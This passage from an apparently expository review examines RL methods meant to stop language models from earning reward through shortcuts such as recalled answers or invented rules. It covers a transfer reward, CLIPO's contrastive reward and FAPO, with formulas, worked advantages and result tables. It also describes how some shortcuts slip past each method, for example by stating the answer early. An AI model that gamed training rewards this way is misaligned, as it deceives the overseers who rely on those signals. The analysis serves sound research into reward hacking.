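A shortcut may produce the right answer without producing text that helps anyone else find it. Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, turn this into a reward. They cut a response at a random point between 30 and 90 per cent of its length and give the question and the first part to a smaller model, called the receiver. The receiver continues once, and the original response earns a transfer reward of 1 if the receiver reaches the correct answer. The total is

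R = 0.1 × correctness + transfer reward + format reward.

A successful continuation therefore counts ten times as much as the original answer, so a wrong answer with a useful opening can receive a higher reward than a correct answer with an unhelpful opening.

This amounts to a substantial penalty on some correct answers. Suppose that only the three derivations among the eight responses to the divisor question lead the receiver to 24. If all eight have the same format reward, the advantage is +1.29 for the derivations, −0.69 for the shortcuts and −0.89 for the wrong answers. Training therefore makes the shortcuts less likely, even though it does not label them as flawed.

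The table compares ordinary RLVR with the transfer reward for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Majority accuracy is the share of questions on which the most common of 64 answers was correct.

| Test | Average accuracy, RLVR | Average accuracy, transfer | Majority accuracy, RLVR | Majority accuracy, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 76.2% | 77.0% | 82.2% | 84.2% |
| GSM8K | 89.4% | 92.0% | 92.9% | 94.2% |
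| AIME 2024 | 11.6% | 14.8% | 18.9% | 21.1% |
| AMC 2023 | 52.8% | 53.5% | 61.7% | 67.5% |

The extra model added about 7 per cent to the computation in each training step. On MATH-500, the model trained with the transfer reward reached 76.2 per cent after 40 steps, while ordinary training took 100 steps. But the results varied with the models used. When both the trained model and the receiver were Llama models, majority accuracy rose from 59.8 to 63.4 per cent, while average accuracy fell from 50.0 to 45.0 per cent.

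Lee and colleagues didn't measure how many correct responses had sound reasoning. They print one pair of solutions to show an improvement, but the solution they call inconsistent has no obvious error. It merely switches from n back to j + k after defining the two as equal. Majority accuracy doesn't measure soundness either, because a model that always recalls the right answer would score perfectly.

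A shortcut can also earn the transfer reward if it states the answer early. The response that opens with "24" and then invents a rule gives the receiver an answer to copy. Lee and colleagues describe no filter for this, although they could delete the answer before the handover, as Yu and colleagues did when measuring the sufficiency of reasoning. A receiver that can solve the question without help would also succeed after any opening that doesn't mislead it, so its success would be weak evidence about the reasoning.

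A single continuation can also fail by chance. If it fails for only one response in an all-correct group, that response gets the same large penalty as a lone response flagged by FAPO's judge, even if its reasoning is sound.

### Making correct responses more alike

In *CLIPO*, Cui, Cheng and colleagues (2026) assume that correct solutions share an underlying logic while their errors are unrelated. Their method therefore favours correct responses that resemble one another in the model's internal representations.

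It averages the model's hidden states over a response and passes the result through a small trainable layer, which produces a list of numbers called an embedding. For each correct response y, it picks another correct response at random as a partner. The contrastive loss is

L(y) = −log [exp(similarity(y, partner)/τ) / Σ exp(similarity(y, other)/τ)],

where the sum runs over the group and τ is a temperature. The loss is small when y is much closer to its partner than to the other responses. Training adjusts the extra layer to reduce this loss, and also uses the loss to set the reward:

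correct response: R = 1 − min(0.2 × L(y), 0.5)

wrong response: R = 0.

The adjustment can only lower the reward of a correct response, by up to half. It applies only to groups with at least two correct responses and one wrong one, so it has no effect on questions the model always answers correctly.

Suppose that four of eight responses use the invented divisor rule, two derive the answer and two are wrong. Assume that responses of the same kind have nearly identical embeddings, different kinds are far apart, and the sum leaves out the response itself. A shortcut is paired with another shortcut three times in five. Its loss is then log 3, or about 1.1, which reduces its reward by 0.22. Otherwise its reward falls by the maximum of 0.5, so its average reward is about 0.67. A derivation is paired with the other derivation only one time in five, so its average reward is 0.60.

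The resulting advantages are about +0.66 for shortcuts and +0.41 for derivations. Ordinary training would give both +0.58. If four responses were derivations and two were shortcuts, derivations would get the larger advantage. The method therefore strengthens whichever approach is most common among the correct responses, which is a problem if training has already made a successful shortcut common. ROAR, which also rewards agreement, has the same weakness.

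When Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K, average accuracy over eight tests was 63.3 per cent with their method and 62.1 per cent with GRPO. The largest gain, from 50.8 to 54.2 per cent, was on a harder variant of the training problems. With a 7-billion-parameter model trained on MATH, the average over six tests rose from 42.3 to 43.6 per cent. On problems with simple changes, accuracy rose from 64.8 to 67.2 per cent.

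Better performance on altered problems fits the idea that the model relied less on memorised solutions, but Cui and colleagues measured only final answers. They didn't test groups in which most correct responses shared a shortcut. Adding the method to DAPO in the GSM8K experiment produced a gain of only 0.1 points.

### How the remedies compare with penalties

The remedies have different costs and blind spots. FAPO is included as an example of a penalty that relies on a judge.

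| Method | What it needs | Shortcuts it can discourage | Shortcuts it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORT questions | New questions, sources and a strong test agent | Known cheap routes in search tasks | Routes that remain after revision |
| NOPO | A checker with reliable rejections | Guesses that often fail | Recalled answers and any method that always passes |
| Transfer reward | A second model and one continuation per response | Responses whose openings don't help the receiver | Answers stated early, or questions the receiver can solve alone |
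| CLIPO | A small extra layer and groups with mixed results | Shortcuts unlike most correct responses | Shortcuts that most correct responses share |
| FAPO | A judge that reads the reasoning | Any flaw the judge recognises, even if most responses share it | Recalled answers with convincing derivations |

None of the last four methods requires new questions, and only FAPO requires a judge of the reasoning during training. NOPO and CLIPO also need no samples beyond the usual group, though CLIPO scored slightly better with larger groups. All four could miss a recalled answer that has a carefully written justification. New questions on unfamiliar subjects can prevent recall, but someone has to keep producing them as later models learn the old ones.

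None of the papers on the first four methods compares its results with a penalty on flawed correct responses. NOPO is compared with GRPO and other ways of using an incomplete checker, while the transfer reward and CLIPO are compared with ordinary RLVR methods. Deng and colleagues compare their questions with other search datasets. The models, training data and tests also differ too much to rank the methods by their reported gains. For example, CLIPO's gain of 1.3 points on mathematics and FAPO's gain of 3.8 were measured on models of different sizes and with different sets of tests.
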